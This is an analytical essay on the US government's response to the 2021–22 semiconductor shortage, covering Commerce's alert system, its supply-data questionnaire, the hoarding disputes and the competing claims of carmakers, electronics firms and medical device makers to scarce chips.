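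Washington formalized its response only after these closures. Commerce launched the Microelectronics Early Alert System at the start of October, according to S&P Global. An alert about a plant like the one in Muar would have gone through these steps:

1. **Someone reports the closure.** A carmaker or chip company emails Commerce, or staff at the US embassy notice that the plant has stopped. Companies report voluntarily and can mark business secrets as confidential.
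2. **Commerce checks it.** Officials ask the company for details and pass the information to the task force.
3. **Diplomats approach the foreign government.** They might ask it to let the plant reopen, or to apply an existing exemption consistently. Experts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US aid agency can advise on how to run the plant safely.
4. **The foreign government decides.** If it agrees, the plant reopens with whatever staff are healthy and able to travel.

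Reopening a plant even a few days sooner could matter. Suppose a carmaker gets one chip only from the Muar plant and has five days' stock, with no more on the way. An 11-day closure leaves it without the chip for six days. If diplomats get the plant open four days sooner, it goes without for only two. This is the best case, since a plant that reopens with 60 percent of its workers will probably not return to full output, and chips take time to package, test and ship. The alert also doesn't affect which customer gets the first batch.

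Raimondo visited Malaysia that November and discussed chip manufacturing with its leaders, according to the U.S. Embassy in Malaysia's *Readout of Secretary Gina M. Raimondo's Official Visit to Malaysia* (2021). The two governments later signed a memorandum of cooperation on making chip supply chains more resilient. It set out guiding principles, so it gave American buyers no claim on Malaysian output.

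### Did any of this move chips?

In its one-year report, the White House credited the alert system with "fewer and less-disruptive plant shutdowns". The report gave exact figures for containers, but it named no chip plant that had stayed open or reopened early, and it did not count the days saved. Malaysia's outbreak was already easing when the system began, and vaccination was spreading, so closures would probably have become rarer anyway. Embassy staff may well have helped to reopen particular plants, but companies and foreign officials had good reasons to keep their conversations with them private.

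The Department of Commerce also pointed to new partnerships, noting that Ford had announced one with GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, "following a White House-led industry convening", and that General Motors had made similar arrangements with seven chipmakers. But the department said Ford and GlobalFoundries were going to explore ways to develop future chips and meet future demand. That could help in the next shortage, but it did not supply microcontrollers in 2021. After a year of plant closures, carmakers also had strong reasons to seek such deals without any prompting.

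The department also listed fabs running above 90 percent of capacity as progress since early 2021. By its own figures, they had been doing so since the second quarter of 2020, before Biden took office. Strong demand was enough reason for chipmakers to run their fabs hard without government pressure. In the same document, the department reported that the companies it surveyed expected no relief within six months.

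Outside experts had doubted from the start that the review would do much for the shortage. In *Experts React*, a collection of comments from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, James Andrew Lewis called the shortage "the hardest task". He thought better information could make carmakers less likely to misjudge demand in the future. A commentary in the Taipei Times that June argued that the report's goals would take years and billions of dollars, and that the best thing Washington could do for its chip supply was to keep Taiwan secure.

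Intel proposed increasing production by making silicon wafers at a factory in Chengdu, China, where work could have started by the end of 2022. The administration strongly discouraged the plan on security grounds, according to a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral that cited people familiar with the discussions. Intel was seeking federal subsidies at the time, so it had reason to comply. The decision probably had little effect on the shortage, since many kinds of chips were in surplus by late 2022. But it suggests that the administration would accept a longer shortage to avoid adding production in China.

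The meetings and alerts probably saved some days of production at a few plants and helped carmakers understand their suppliers. There is no good evidence that they ended the overall shortage any sooner.

### What lasted

Some of the emergency measures became routine. In October 2023 Commerce updated the alert system, now called the Semiconductor Alert Mechanism, according to Electronics360's *US updates semiconductor supply chain alert system* (2023). Companies could now report any disruption to chip production, whether or not COVID was the cause. The same year Biden created a White House Council on Supply Chain Resilience. At its first meeting, Commerce presented the work of its new Supply Chain Center, according to EMSNow's *Biden-Harris Administration Highlights Commerce Actions at Launch of White House Council*.

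The first four-yearly review came out in December 2024, a month before Biden left office. By then Commerce had built a tool called SCALE to assess supply-chain risks across the economy, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Marks Progress Strengthening America's Supply Chains* (2024). That year the department also studied overlooked risks in the supply chains of AI data centers, with help from more than 35 companies. It planned two crisis exercises with industry for 2025, one on chemicals and one on an unnamed emerging technology.

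The United States had also joined 13 Indo-Pacific countries in a supply-chain agreement that took effect in February 2024 and included a network for warning of disruptions. Malaysia and Vietnam are members, but Taiwan, where a disruption would do the most damage, is not.

Much of this depended on the president's interest. Biden set up the council by executive action, so a successor could abolish it or stop calling meetings. The alert mechanism outlasted his administration. In July 2026 companies could still report disruptions by email, according to the International Trade Administration's *Semiconductor Alert Mechanism* page. Officials review the reports and may raise them with foreign governments, but companies are not required to submit them.

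## What happened when the Commerce Department demanded supply data?

By September 2021, Commerce officials had spent months asking companies how they allocated their chips, and many had refused to share the data. Meetings that brought different industries together had not changed this (Leonard, 2021, *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data*). On September 23, the day of the third White House meeting, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave companies 45 days to answer the department's questionnaire. Answering was voluntary, but Raimondo warned that she might use the Defense Production Act (DPA): "if they don't comply, then they'll leave me no choice."

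### The accusations of hoarding

Raimondo wanted the data partly to find out whether anyone was hoarding chips. She told Leonard that some buyers had been accused of ordering two or three times what they needed and stockpiling the extra. Suppliers said they could no longer tell how much of the demand was real. Buyers complained that suppliers promised one quantity and then offered half.

Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman, had been making the accusation since at least March, when he said uncertainty over US-China relations had led some companies to double their orders (Bloomberg, *U.S.-China Tensions Worsen Chip Crunch, TSMC Chairman Says*, 2021). That autumn he told TIME that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, so somebody had to be accumulating them. His staff had compared several kinds of data to work out which customers really needed chips, and TSMC then delayed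 some orders from valued customers whose need seemed less urgent.

Carmakers had been blaming TSMC for the shortage, so Liu had a motive to point elsewhere. His evidence can also be explained without hoarding, because a factory that lacks one chip can't finish its products, and the other chips it has bought pile up. But TSMC's suspicions were probably not just an excuse, since it could see orders from hundreds of companies and was willing to annoy good customers based on what it saw.

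### What Commerce asked

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys industry, issued the questionnaire. Its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) set a deadline of November 8 and contained 13 questions for producers, their suppliers and distributors, and another 13 for buyers. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) describes all 26 as questions for chipmakers, twice the number meant for them.

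The main questions were:

| Subject | Producers and distributors | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Chip types, nodes and annual sales since 2019 | Which chips were hardest to get |
| Orders | Which products had the largest backlogs; how new orders compared with billings | Purchases in 2019 and 2021, monthly orders, and what they would buy if supply were unlimited |
| Trading partners | The top three customers for each backlogged product, and each customer's share of sales | The share of orders placed through distributors |
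| Lead times | In 2019 and now, for each stage of production | In 2019 and now |
| Inventory | Normal and current stock, in days | Stock in 2019 and now, in days |
| Shortfalls | How they allocated chips when demand exceeded capacity | How much production they had delayed or suspended, and whether suppliers had broken delivery promises |

Companies could mark answers as confidential, but then had to file a public version without them. The question about allocation was central to what Raimondo's staff had been trying to learn, but the summary of results Commerce published in January left out the answers.

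### Why customer data was the sore point

Chipmakers objected most to naming their customers. Suppose a chipmaker reports that three phone companies buy 40, 20 and 10 percent of one of its chips, and that it has 60 days of stock. If this information leaks, a rival knows whom to approach, and the phone companies know they can push for a lower price.

A source told Lee and Yang (2021), in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*, that memory makers felt especially exposed because one memory design goes into many devices. Memory makers also had the least to do with the shortage, since memory chips were not in short supply.

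Chipmakers had legal as well as commercial reasons to keep customer information confidential. Samsung said its contracts did not allow it to disclose customers. TSMC's business depends on chip designers trusting it with their plans, and Apple alone accounted for about a quarter of its sales.

Some of the customers were also Chinese. An analyst at SK Securities told Lee and Yang that giving these customers' details to Washington carried geopolitical risks. His concern was reasonable, because the bureau collecting the forms also enforced the export controls under which TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei.

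### Resistance in Taiwan, South Korea and China

Taiwan's economic ministry said on October 2 that the island's chipmakers would not give up trade secrets without their customers' consent. Four days later TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). An opposition leader in parliament asked whether TSMC could stay competitive if it gave Washington everything. An investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customer names to foreign governments. A government minister on TSMC's board assured legislators that the company would not hand over confidential customer data, according to Hsu and Wang's *TSMC would not reveal confidential customer information to the US*.

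In South Korea the government led the protest. On October 6 the trade ministry complained that the request was vast and covered operational secrets. On October 14 the finance minister, Hong Nam-ki, raised the companies' concerns with US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen (Son, 2021, *Hong Nam-ki Meets Yellen Directly to Convey Concerns of Korean Companies*). The government's tone was softer a week later, when the industry minister, Moon Sung-wook, told a parliamentary committee that companies were preparing whatever they could share without breaking contracts or Korean law (Reuters, 2021, *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request amid Taiwan, S.Korea concerns*).

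No Chinese company was directly involved, but people in China's chip industry feared that Washington would use the data to choose targets for sanctions, according to Shen's *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others*. When the companies submitted their data, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN presented it as a capitulation in *Top chip firms surrender to U.S. request in submitting data* (2021). A semiconductor analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* saw little threat, since the companies had not violated their customers' rights.

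### What the companies handed over

Commerce eased its demand before the deadline. According to Hankyoreh, the department let chipmakers group their sales under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of naming customers. ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* also describes this as a retreat that took the industry's anger into account.

TSMC filed on November 5, three days early. Jeong, in *TSMC Submits Semiconductor Data to US Government with Three Days Left*, described its public form as mostly blank. Kim, Kim and Jung, in *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*, covered the South Korean companies. Together with Lee and Yang's report, these accounts show how differently companies answered:

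| Company | What it filed | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | A public form with its nodes, product mix and revenue, and two confidential files | Customer-specific information |
| Samsung | Confidential files only | Customer data and inventory volumes |
| SK Hynix (South Korean memory maker) | A mix of public and confidential data, with inventory reportedly grouped by industry | Customer names and inventory by product |
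| ASE (Taiwanese packaging company) | A mostly blank public form and a confidential data sheet | Most answers, from the public version |
| Tower (Israeli foundry) | A description of its customers' industries | Customer names |
| Hyundai and Kia | Reportedly nothing, after consulting the South Korean government | Everything |

The public learned almost nothing from TSMC's form. It listed revenue of $34.6 billion for 2019 and $45.05 billion for 2020, and a forecast of $56.6 billion for 2021. TSMC had already given investors a similar forecast, according to the Taipei Times' *TSMC answers US chip supply chain request*. The public version left out inventories and bottlenecks, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). TSMC may have covered both in the confidential files.

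Kim and colleagues counted 189 submissions on the government website on deadline day. That count probably includes multiple files from some companies, since TSMC uploaded three. Carmakers such as General Motors and BMW answered too.

### Did the threat work?

The threat probably persuaded more companies to reply. Many had refused to share data before September, but Bloomberg reported that by the deadline the head of every major chip producer had promised Raimondo an answer. The threat was also believable because Washington had done something similar in 2011, when, according to ETNews, it used the DPA to investigate foreign-made hardware and software after cyberattacks from China.

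But Raimondo had also spent two weeks phoning the chief executives, and her calls may have swayed them as much as the law did. Some companies needed little pressure. More than two weeks before the deadline, Commerce said that Intel, General Motors, Infineon and SK Hynix planned to be "very forthcoming". General Motors was short of chips, so it had good reason to want officials to understand its problem.

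The threat had much less effect on what companies disclosed. The big Asian chipmakers had objected to naming customers from the start, and in the end they didn't. Samsung said it had left the names out after consulting Commerce, which suggests that officials had accepted the omission in advance. SK Hynix, one of the companies the department had praised for openness, reportedly grouped its inventory by industry.

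Commerce had said it would decide whether to compel answers based on how many companies replied and how good their data was. In January 2022 Raimondo admitted that "in a few instances" the department had not received what it needed. She repeated that she could use her legal powers, but said her staff would go "company by company" instead, and she would not name the companies that had fallen short (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*).

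Washington had reasons to avoid a fight. It wanted TSMC and Samsung to build fabs in the United States, and Samsung chose a Texas site for a $17 billion plant that same season. It also had to consider the South Korean government. Moon met Raimondo the day after the deadline and said afterward that both sides had confirmed the request was a one-time measure, according to ANI's *SKorea-US cooperation to stabilise semiconductor supply chain* (2021). He added that this didn't rule out further requests. Demanding customer lists would have put these relationships at risk, and officials didn't need the lists to find out which types of chip were short.

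### The January 2022 results

Commerce published its findings on January 25, 2022. It had received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chipmaker. Companies chose whether to reply and how much to reveal, so the respondents were not a random sample. The department published only totals, medians and general descriptions.

Buyers said that median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, and that supply had not kept up. *Commerce Dept survey uncovers ‘alarming’ chip shortages in the US* (Swanson and Edmondson, 2022) reports that some chips took twice as long to get as before, and a few took as long as a year. Companies most often blamed a lack of fab capacity, followed by shortages of materials and packaging.

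The department also listed among its findings that fabs were running at more than 90 percent of capacity, but the chart it published in support came from the Semiconductor Industry Association. The figure may therefore not be an independent check on the industry's claims about itself.

The most useful finding was probably the list of nodes where shortages were worst. The Department of Commerce gave these examples:

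- **Microcontrollers:** 40, 90, 150, 180 and 250 nanometers.
- **Analog chips**, used for jobs such as managing power: 40, 130, 160, 180 and 800 nanometers.
- **Optoelectronic chips**, used in sensors and switches: 65, 110 and 180 nanometers.

These are all legacy nodes, and the department's list has nothing newer than 40 nanometers. Swanson and Edmondson, however, wrote that the shortage had also affected the advanced chips that AI needs.

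### Five days of inventory

Buyers' median inventory fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021, and this figure drew the most attention. It covers only the chips that each buyer found hardest to acquire, and it is based on just 25 buyers, according to Knight, in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels*. Even if all 25 answered accurately, a median below five days means only that at least 13 of them held less than that, and the other 12 could have held any amount.

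The way buyers picked the chips also exaggerates the fall in inventories. Suppose a carmaker uses 500 kinds of chip and held about 40 days' stock of each in 2019. By 2021 it has three days' stock of ten kinds and 50 days' stock of the rest. When asked which chips are hardest to get, it lists those ten. Its inventory then appears to have collapsed, even though it holds more chips overall than before.

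The scarcest chips are still the right ones to look at for judging how easily a factory could close. One missing chip can stop an assembly line, so the carmaker in the example really is three days from a shutdown. But these chips are close to the worst choice for judging whether companies were hoarding, because a buyer with a big stockpile of a chip would be unlikely to list it as hard to get.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, a press release issued with the results to support the subsidy bill, omits the qualification and gives the five-day figure as the median inventory of chip buyers in general. Raimondo did the same when she spoke to reporters.

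### Did the data settle the hoarding charge?

Shepardson reported that Raimondo said the survey did not show evidence of hoarding. That is weak evidence that hoarding was rare, because buyers described their own stocks, and a company with a secret stockpile could leave it out or ignore the questionnaire. That autumn, TIME reported that many Chinese companies were stockpiling chips for fear of American sanctions. If so, some of the hoarding was by companies that were very unlikely to tell the US government about it.

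Duplicate orders are even harder to detect, because the buyer may hold no extra chips. Suppose a parts supplier needs 1 million microcontrollers and orders 1 million from each of three chipmakers, planning to cancel two of the orders later. Each chipmaker sees an ordinary order. If all three report the customer's name, an official can add up the orders, compare the total of 3 million with what the supplier uses, and ask about the difference. If they report only "automotive" sales, the official can't distinguish the duplicates from the car industry's other orders.

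The buyers' form also offered a way to look for over-ordering, since it asked about both monthly orders and actual purchases. But a wide gap between the two could mean either that a company was over-ordering or that its suppliers were failing to deliver. Officials needed the sellers' records to tell which was true, and Commerce gave up its best chance of checking when it accepted sales figures grouped by industry.

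TSMC could investigate its own customers more closely than the government could, and it had already acted on what it found. Chips for phones and computers were in surplus by late 2022, which could have resulted from earlier stockpiling, from the slump in sales of those products, or from both. Some hoarding probably took place, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

### What Commerce did with the answers

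The department promised to work with industry on the scarcest nodes "in the coming weeks" and to pursue companies whose answers were incomplete. Shepardson reported that it was also sharing its findings with foreign governments. Knowing more about the nodes gave officials a clearer idea of whom to call, but it couldn't create capacity. Bloomberg's *Biden Team Says Global Chip Shortage to Stretch Through 2022* (2022) concluded that the department had all but conceded it was powerless to clear the bottlenecks.

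The answers were also too old to guide deliveries. The inventory data dated from September, and the results came out four months later. By then, a buyer with five days' stock would have used it up and replaced it about 25 times. Officials could have acted on the confidential files before the public report came out, but a single questionnaire can't show who will run out next week.

Commerce also said it would look into unusually high prices. Raimondo blamed brokers, particularly those selling to carmakers and medical device makers, according to Auto Finance News. The department did not name any brokers or prices. Without price controls or a presidential designation of chips as scarce, it had few ways to punish anyone it found charging such prices.

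Officials never publicly identified a shipment of chips that reached a buyer because of the questionnaire. They used the results most visibly to argue for the subsidies in Congress.

### Could a compulsory survey have reached foreign companies?

A compulsory survey would have removed the chipmakers' main excuses. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company must answer even if it has signed a private confidentiality agreement, so Samsung could not have relied on its contracts. A company also fails to comply if it gives totals where the survey asks for specifics, so SK Hynix could not have grouped its inventory by industry.

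The rules let the bureau exempt companies with no physical presence in the United States, which implies that a foreign company with an American plant or office should expect to answer. Samsung already ran a plant in Austin, and TSMC was building one in Arizona. An industry source quoted in *US survey findings on chip shortage rattle global chipmakers* (Park and Do, 2022) said that leading foundries with US plants would have no choice but to respond, even if that meant sharing sensitive information.

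In practice, forcing companies to hand over the data might have been harder. Samsung's Austin plant could hardly have refused to say who bought the chips it made. But if Commerce had wanted the customer lists for fabs in South Korea, Samsung could have argued that the records belonged to the parent company and were protected by Korean law or by its contracts. An American judge might have ordered Samsung to produce them anyway. Kim and colleagues quoted a researcher at a South Korean institute who wanted legal measures ready in case Washington's demands became unreasonable. In Taiwan, if the investor had won the court case, TSMC could have faced an American order to disclose its customers and a Taiwanese order not to. A dispute like that could easily have outlasted the worst of the shortage.

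Commerce could have avoided much of this by compelling chip buyers to provide data instead. American companies accounted for 65 percent of TSMC's sales, according to TIME, and each of them knew what it had ordered. Officials could have added up their answers to reconstruct most of TSMC's order book without getting any customer names from TSMC. The same survey could have covered carmakers and parts suppliers with American factories, including Hyundai and Kia. These companies were among those best able to show whether anyone was ordering the same chips twice.

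## Who should get scarce chips when carmakers and electronics firms compete?

Even with a complete list of orders, officials would not have known whose to fill first. When Commerce sent out its questionnaire, carmakers, appliance makers and chip companies had been arguing over who should come first for most of a year. Carmakers wanted a larger share of the chips from existing fabs and a guaranteed share of the capacity that Congress was planning to subsidize.

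### What the carmakers asked for

Senators from car-making states wrote to Brian Deese at the White House on February 2, 2021, asking him to take up the shortage with chip-producing countries and the leading chipmakers (Office of Senator Peters, 2021). Later that month, eight governors wrote to President Biden that other governments were urging chip companies to "temporarily reallocate a modest portion of their current production" to car chips, and asked him to do the same (State of Michigan, *Governor Whitmer Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Biden Administration Action*, 2021).

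The best-known proposal concerned future fabs. Leonard and colleagues reported that it came from the American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. The council wanted at least 25 percent of federal support for building fabs to go to plants that committed at least 25 percent of their capacity to automotive-grade chips. If Congress spent $40 billion on fabs, at least $10 billion would go to such plants, which could use up to three-quarters of their capacity for other chips. If every dollar bought the same capacity, carmakers would be guaranteed only about 6 percent of the subsidized capacity. The real figure would probably have been higher, because fabs for older nodes are usually cheaper to build.

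None of this could have gotten chips to carmakers in 2021. In May, the United Auto Workers union and the parts makers backed a looser version of the 25 percent rule. They asked Congress to fund plants that would reserve an unspecified share of their capacity for car chips (Shepardson, 2021, *Auto sector urges U.S. Congress to help fund its computer chip needs*). Congress did not adopt the rule, though it later set aside $2 billion for legacy chips.

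A tax incentive to help chipmakers add lines in existing fabs or switch lines to different products got less notice but might have worked sooner. Bozzella (2021) asked senators for one in *Statement of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation*, testimony for a trade group whose members make nearly all the cars sold in the United States. The incentive would have given chipmakers a reason to make more car chips without anyone ordering them to.

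### How many jobs were at stake?

Carmakers' main argument was about jobs. Bozzella said the industry employed roughly 10 million Americans and made up nearly 6 percent of GDP, and warned that the shortage could cut US production by 1.3 million vehicles that year. A UAW official told a House hearing in May that the shortage had already caused layoffs of "tens of thousands of workers", the Taipei Times reported. Ford expected to lose half of its second-quarter production.

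Later estimates put lost production in North America well above 1.3 million vehicles. But the 10 million jobs figure exaggerates what was at risk, because it comes from an industry model that includes people who sell, repair and rent cars. A mechanic doesn't lose work when an assembly plant closes for two weeks, and may gain some as drivers keep their old cars longer. The senators' claim that each assembly job creates or supports ten others has a similar problem, because a temporary shutdown doesn't eliminate ten other jobs for every idle worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 27,000 jobs lost in vehicle and parts manufacturing in April 2021, which is probably closer to the immediate effect, although chips may not explain all of them.

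Other industries that needed chips also employed many people. In NEMA (2021), a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association and two other trade groups said they were "dismayed" that she wanted to prioritize carmakers. Their members made electrical equipment, home appliances, and heating and cooling systems, and employed more than 2.6 million people. Some of their products went into hospitals, water systems and the power grid. The groups wanted officials to make sure chips were "fairly allocated across industry sectors" and to stop making statements that favored one sector.

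They did not define "fairly". If it meant filling the same percentage of every order, the companies that had inflated their orders would do best. The total number of jobs in each industry doesn't settle who should get the chips either, because that depends on how much each industry loses for each chip it goes without.

### Who had cancelled their orders?

Opponents of giving carmakers priority argued that the carmakers were largely responsible for the shortage. Hammond-Chambers (2021), in *A Chip Problem of Detroit's Own Making*, blamed it mainly on their decision to cut orders in early 2020. He ran the US-Taiwan Business Council, which promotes trade between the two, so he was not neutral. But TSMC's figures support him. Its revenue from car chips fell by 7 percent in 2020 while its total revenue grew by at least a quarter, according to TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing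 Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021). Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said chipmakers had warned carmakers in early 2020 that cutting orders was risky, according to TimesLIVE's *Taiwan says chipmakers to prioritise auto chips amid global shortage* (2021).

Electronics companies had kept ordering chips and risked being left with unsold goods. If a government moves carmakers ahead of them, electronics companies have less reason to take that risk again. Carmakers that expect a rescue also have less reason to hold stock or pay to reserve capacity, so the next shortage could be worse. Hammond-Chambers also objected to governments pressing companies to change binding contracts. Customers delayed by a rated order get no compensation.

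The argument has limits, because many of the people harmed by the carmakers' mistake, including assembly workers and buyers of used cars, had no part in it. The cancellations also don't explain the whole shortage, since the Texas freeze and the Renesas fire cut supplies that carmakers had ordered. In *One letter, two false signals*, Zhu (2021) accused Germany's economy minister of forgetting the rule "first come, first served". That rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it allocates chips without regard to how they will be used.

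Carmakers also seldom bought directly from TSMC. They bought parts from suppliers, who bought chips from chip companies, who ordered wafers from TSMC. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman, told carmakers, "You are my customer's customer's customer", according to the technology news site Verdict. A carmaker could therefore lose its place in the queue because of decisions made two or three companies away.

### Did phones and cars need the same production lines?

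Stopping production of the newest phone processors would not have yielded any microcontrollers, which were made on older nodes. In the last quarter of 2020, TSMC earned 62 percent of its wafer revenue from nodes of 16 nanometers and below, which could not help carmakers short of older chips. Phones brought in 51 percent of its total revenue that quarter and cars 3 percent, but those shares overstate how much capacity could have been shifted from phones to cars.

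But phones also contain simpler chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in August 2022 that smartphones needed two to three times as many power management chips as five years earlier, Bloomberg reported. These chips are made on some of the same old nodes as microcontrollers. Mick Farrell, chief executive of the breathing-device maker ResMed, told suppliers that the same component could go into a phone, a car or a medical device, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive.

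The best evidence of overlap is that TSMC said in May 2021 that it had reallocated some capacity from customers in other industries to car chips, the Taipei Times reported. It is harder to tell how much more it could have moved, because two chips on the same node may still need different processes. A microcontroller usually has built-in memory, for example, and a power chip may have to handle high voltages.

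### A $3 chip and a finished car

At the same event in 2022, Wei said that a 50-cent radio chip had been holding up production of $50,000 cars. A hypothetical example shows why carmakers found this argument persuasive and how it could fail.

Suppose a production line can make 1 million chips a month, for either cars or phones, at $3 each. Carmakers need 400,000 and phone makers need 800,000, so the line is 200,000 short. Each car lacks only this one chip, and its maker loses $4,000 if it can't be built. Phone makers plan to build 600,000 expensive phones and 200,000 cheap ones, and they lose $150 for each expensive phone they can't build and $20 for each cheap one.

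| Rule | Cars built | Phones built | Manufacturers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, with phone makers ahead | 200,000 | 800,000 | $800 million |
| Highest price | 400,000 | 600,000 | $4 million |
| Cars first | 400,000 | 600,000 | $23.5 million |
| Cars first, but carmakers order 600,000 chips | 400,000 | 400,000 | $47 million |

Under the price rule, the makers of cheap phones drop out once the chip costs a little more than $23. Everyone else gets the chips they need but pays at least $20 more for each one, so at least $20 million passes from manufacturers to the chipmaker, on top of the loss in the table.

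Under the priority rule, the price stays at $3. The fab doesn't know which phones are worth most, so it cuts every phone maker's order by a quarter. As a result, 150,000 expensive phones and 50,000 cheap ones don't get built. The outcome is worse than under the price rule, but far better than leaving 200,000 cars unfinished.

The last row shows what happens if carmakers use their priority to build up stock. They take 600,000 chips, put 200,000 in a warehouse and build no extra cars, while phone makers lose half their supply. At $3 a chip, carmakers have little reason to avoid stockpiling, but at $23 or more they would be more hesitant.

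Different assumptions can favor phones over cars. If each car lacked 50 chips from this line instead of one, the carmaker would lose only $80 per missing chip, and an expensive phone would be a better use. If each car also lacked a chip from a fab that had burned down in Japan, giving carmakers priority here would prevent the production of 200,000 phones without finishing any cars. Carmakers therefore had their strongest claim when an otherwise complete vehicle lacked only one or two chips, and an official would have had to know which vehicles those were.

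The example also leaves out the wages of laid-off workers, who benefit only if the carmaker gets the chips. Counting those wages strengthens the case for cars, but the workers would return to work under either the price rule or the priority rule.

### Why not leave it to prices?

Chipmakers raised prices but did not auction their capacity. Wei said TSMC was "firming up" its wafer prices and called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic" (*Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2021). A foundry that wants to keep its customers for decades has good reason not to overcharge them during a shortage.

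Brokers charged as much as buyers would pay. Fujifilm paid one of them $65 for a part, about 44 times the usual $1.49, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical devicemakers plead for computer chips in global shortage*. Paying that price got Fujifilm the part, and high prices also reward companies for adding capacity at old nodes. But in the short run, the money mostly goes to whoever happens to hold the chips.

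Prices also don't reflect benefits that the buyer can't charge for. A ventilator maker may earn a few thousand dollars from each machine, while the patient who needs it would value it far more. A smaller company might lose the bidding for a chip that would do more good in its products. This argument is stronger for prioritizing medical devices than cars, because a carmaker can recover much of a car's value in its price.

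### Medical devices and chipmaking machines

Medical device makers first appealed directly to chip companies. One executive urged suppliers to "take some components from your higher-revenue customers" and give them to him. Boston Scientific, which makes heart devices, also stressed what its products meant for patients and kept up with demand, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

AdvaMed, the medical device makers' trade association, wanted the government to prioritize health care. It called for "a clear and unambiguous message" to chipmakers and for transparency about future allocations, MedTech Dive reported. Doctors joined the appeal in 2022, worried about CPAP machines, which keep patients' airways open during sleep and were already scarce because one manufacturer had recalled 5.2 million devices. In a letter carried by CHEST's *Chip shortages threaten diminished supply of CPAP machines*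 (2022), medical groups asked officials to use their "collective authority" to put medical devices first in chip manufacturing and allocation.

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) led that campaign and met members of Congress and the White House. A senior health official eventually sent a sympathetic letter saying that several departments were working to ease the shortage, but the government did not issue an order in response.

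The companies that make chipmaking machines had a cleverer claim to priority: they needed very few chips, and their machines would help make many more. *Chipping In for Equipment Suppliers*, a paper from their trade association, SEMI, argued that chipmakers could put equipment makers first without changing how they allocated chips to anyone else. Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, was struggling to get $10 chips for them. If a fab needs only one more machine to start another 1,000 wafers a month, and each wafer holds 1,000 microcontrollers, a shortage of a few $10 chips for that machine would delay a million microcontrollers a month.

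This argument is sound, but whether it applies depends on the machine. ASML's most advanced systems print leading-edge chips, so finishing those systems sooner would not have helped a carmaker short of 40-nanometer chips. A machine for an old 200-millimeter line might have helped once installed.

Granting one small claim takes few chips from other buyers, but there were many such claims. TIME cited a Goldman Sachs analysis that found 169 industries affected. The electrical manufacturers' members included makers of medical scanners, so a rule that put the whole car industry first could have delayed a scanner so that a luxury pickup could be built. To avoid this, officials would have had to rank uses instead of industries, and verify what companies told them about where each chip was going.

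### The appeals to Taiwan

While companies argued in Washington, governments were appealing to Taiwan, where TSMC made most of the world's microcontrollers for cars. The main exchanges took place over five months:

- **December 2020:** TSMC heard about the car chip shortage, Liu told CBS News' *Chip shortage highlights U.S. dependence on fragile supply chain*.
- **January 14, 2021:** Wei told investors that car chips were TSMC's "top priority".
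- **January 23–24:** German and international media reported that Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, had written to Wang. He asked her to raise the shortage with TSMC, according to Autoblog (2021). Wang spoke to TSMC executives that Sunday.
- **January 27:** Wang met four Taiwanese foundries. She said the United States, the European Union and Japan had also been in contact.
- **January 28:** TSMC announced that it was speeding up car chips and reallocating wafer capacity, according to Engadget's *TSMC ramps up auto chip production as carmakers wrestle with shortages*.
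- **February 5:** American officials held a videoconference with Wang. Taiwan News had reported that it would be about car chips, but Wang told Reuters beforehand that they would not be a main topic.
- **February 19:** Wang received a letter from Deese thanking her for her efforts. Taiwan's chipmakers were "doing what they should", she said, according to Blanchard (2021), in *Taiwan says receives U.S. letter on auto chips*.
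- **May 5:** The day after Raimondo spoke publicly about her pressure on TSMC, Wang told lawmakers that the company had to follow "commercial norms".

The governments wanted the same chips. Deese thanked Wang for ensuring a "level-playing field for American companies", which Hammond-Chambers took as a sign that Deese feared Taiwan would favor Germany. If the United States, Germany and Japan all ask for their own carmakers to go first, their requests largely cancel out. Together they can still get carmakers supplied before electronics companies, but then electronics companies in the same three countries wait longer.

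Taiwan's health minister, Chen Shih-chung, raised the possibility of trading chips for German vaccines when Taiwan was struggling to get enough, according to *Cooperation, Not Bartering* (2021), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. GPPi judged in October 2021 that Altmaier's appeal had not helped. That may be true for German carmakers, but TSMC was making many more car chips by then.

### What TSMC did for carmakers

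In the first half of 2021, TSMC made about 30 percent more microcontrollers than in the first half of 2020. It expected to finish the year nearly 60 percent above 2020 and about 30 percent above the level before the pandemic. (TSMC gave 2019 as the earlier year in its May statement and 2018 in its July earnings call.)

If TSMC's 2020 output was 100, its plan for 2021 was 160 and its level before the pandemic was about 123. So more than a third of the planned increase would only replace what TSMC had stopped producing when orders fell, and the rest would be new supply that the market badly needed.

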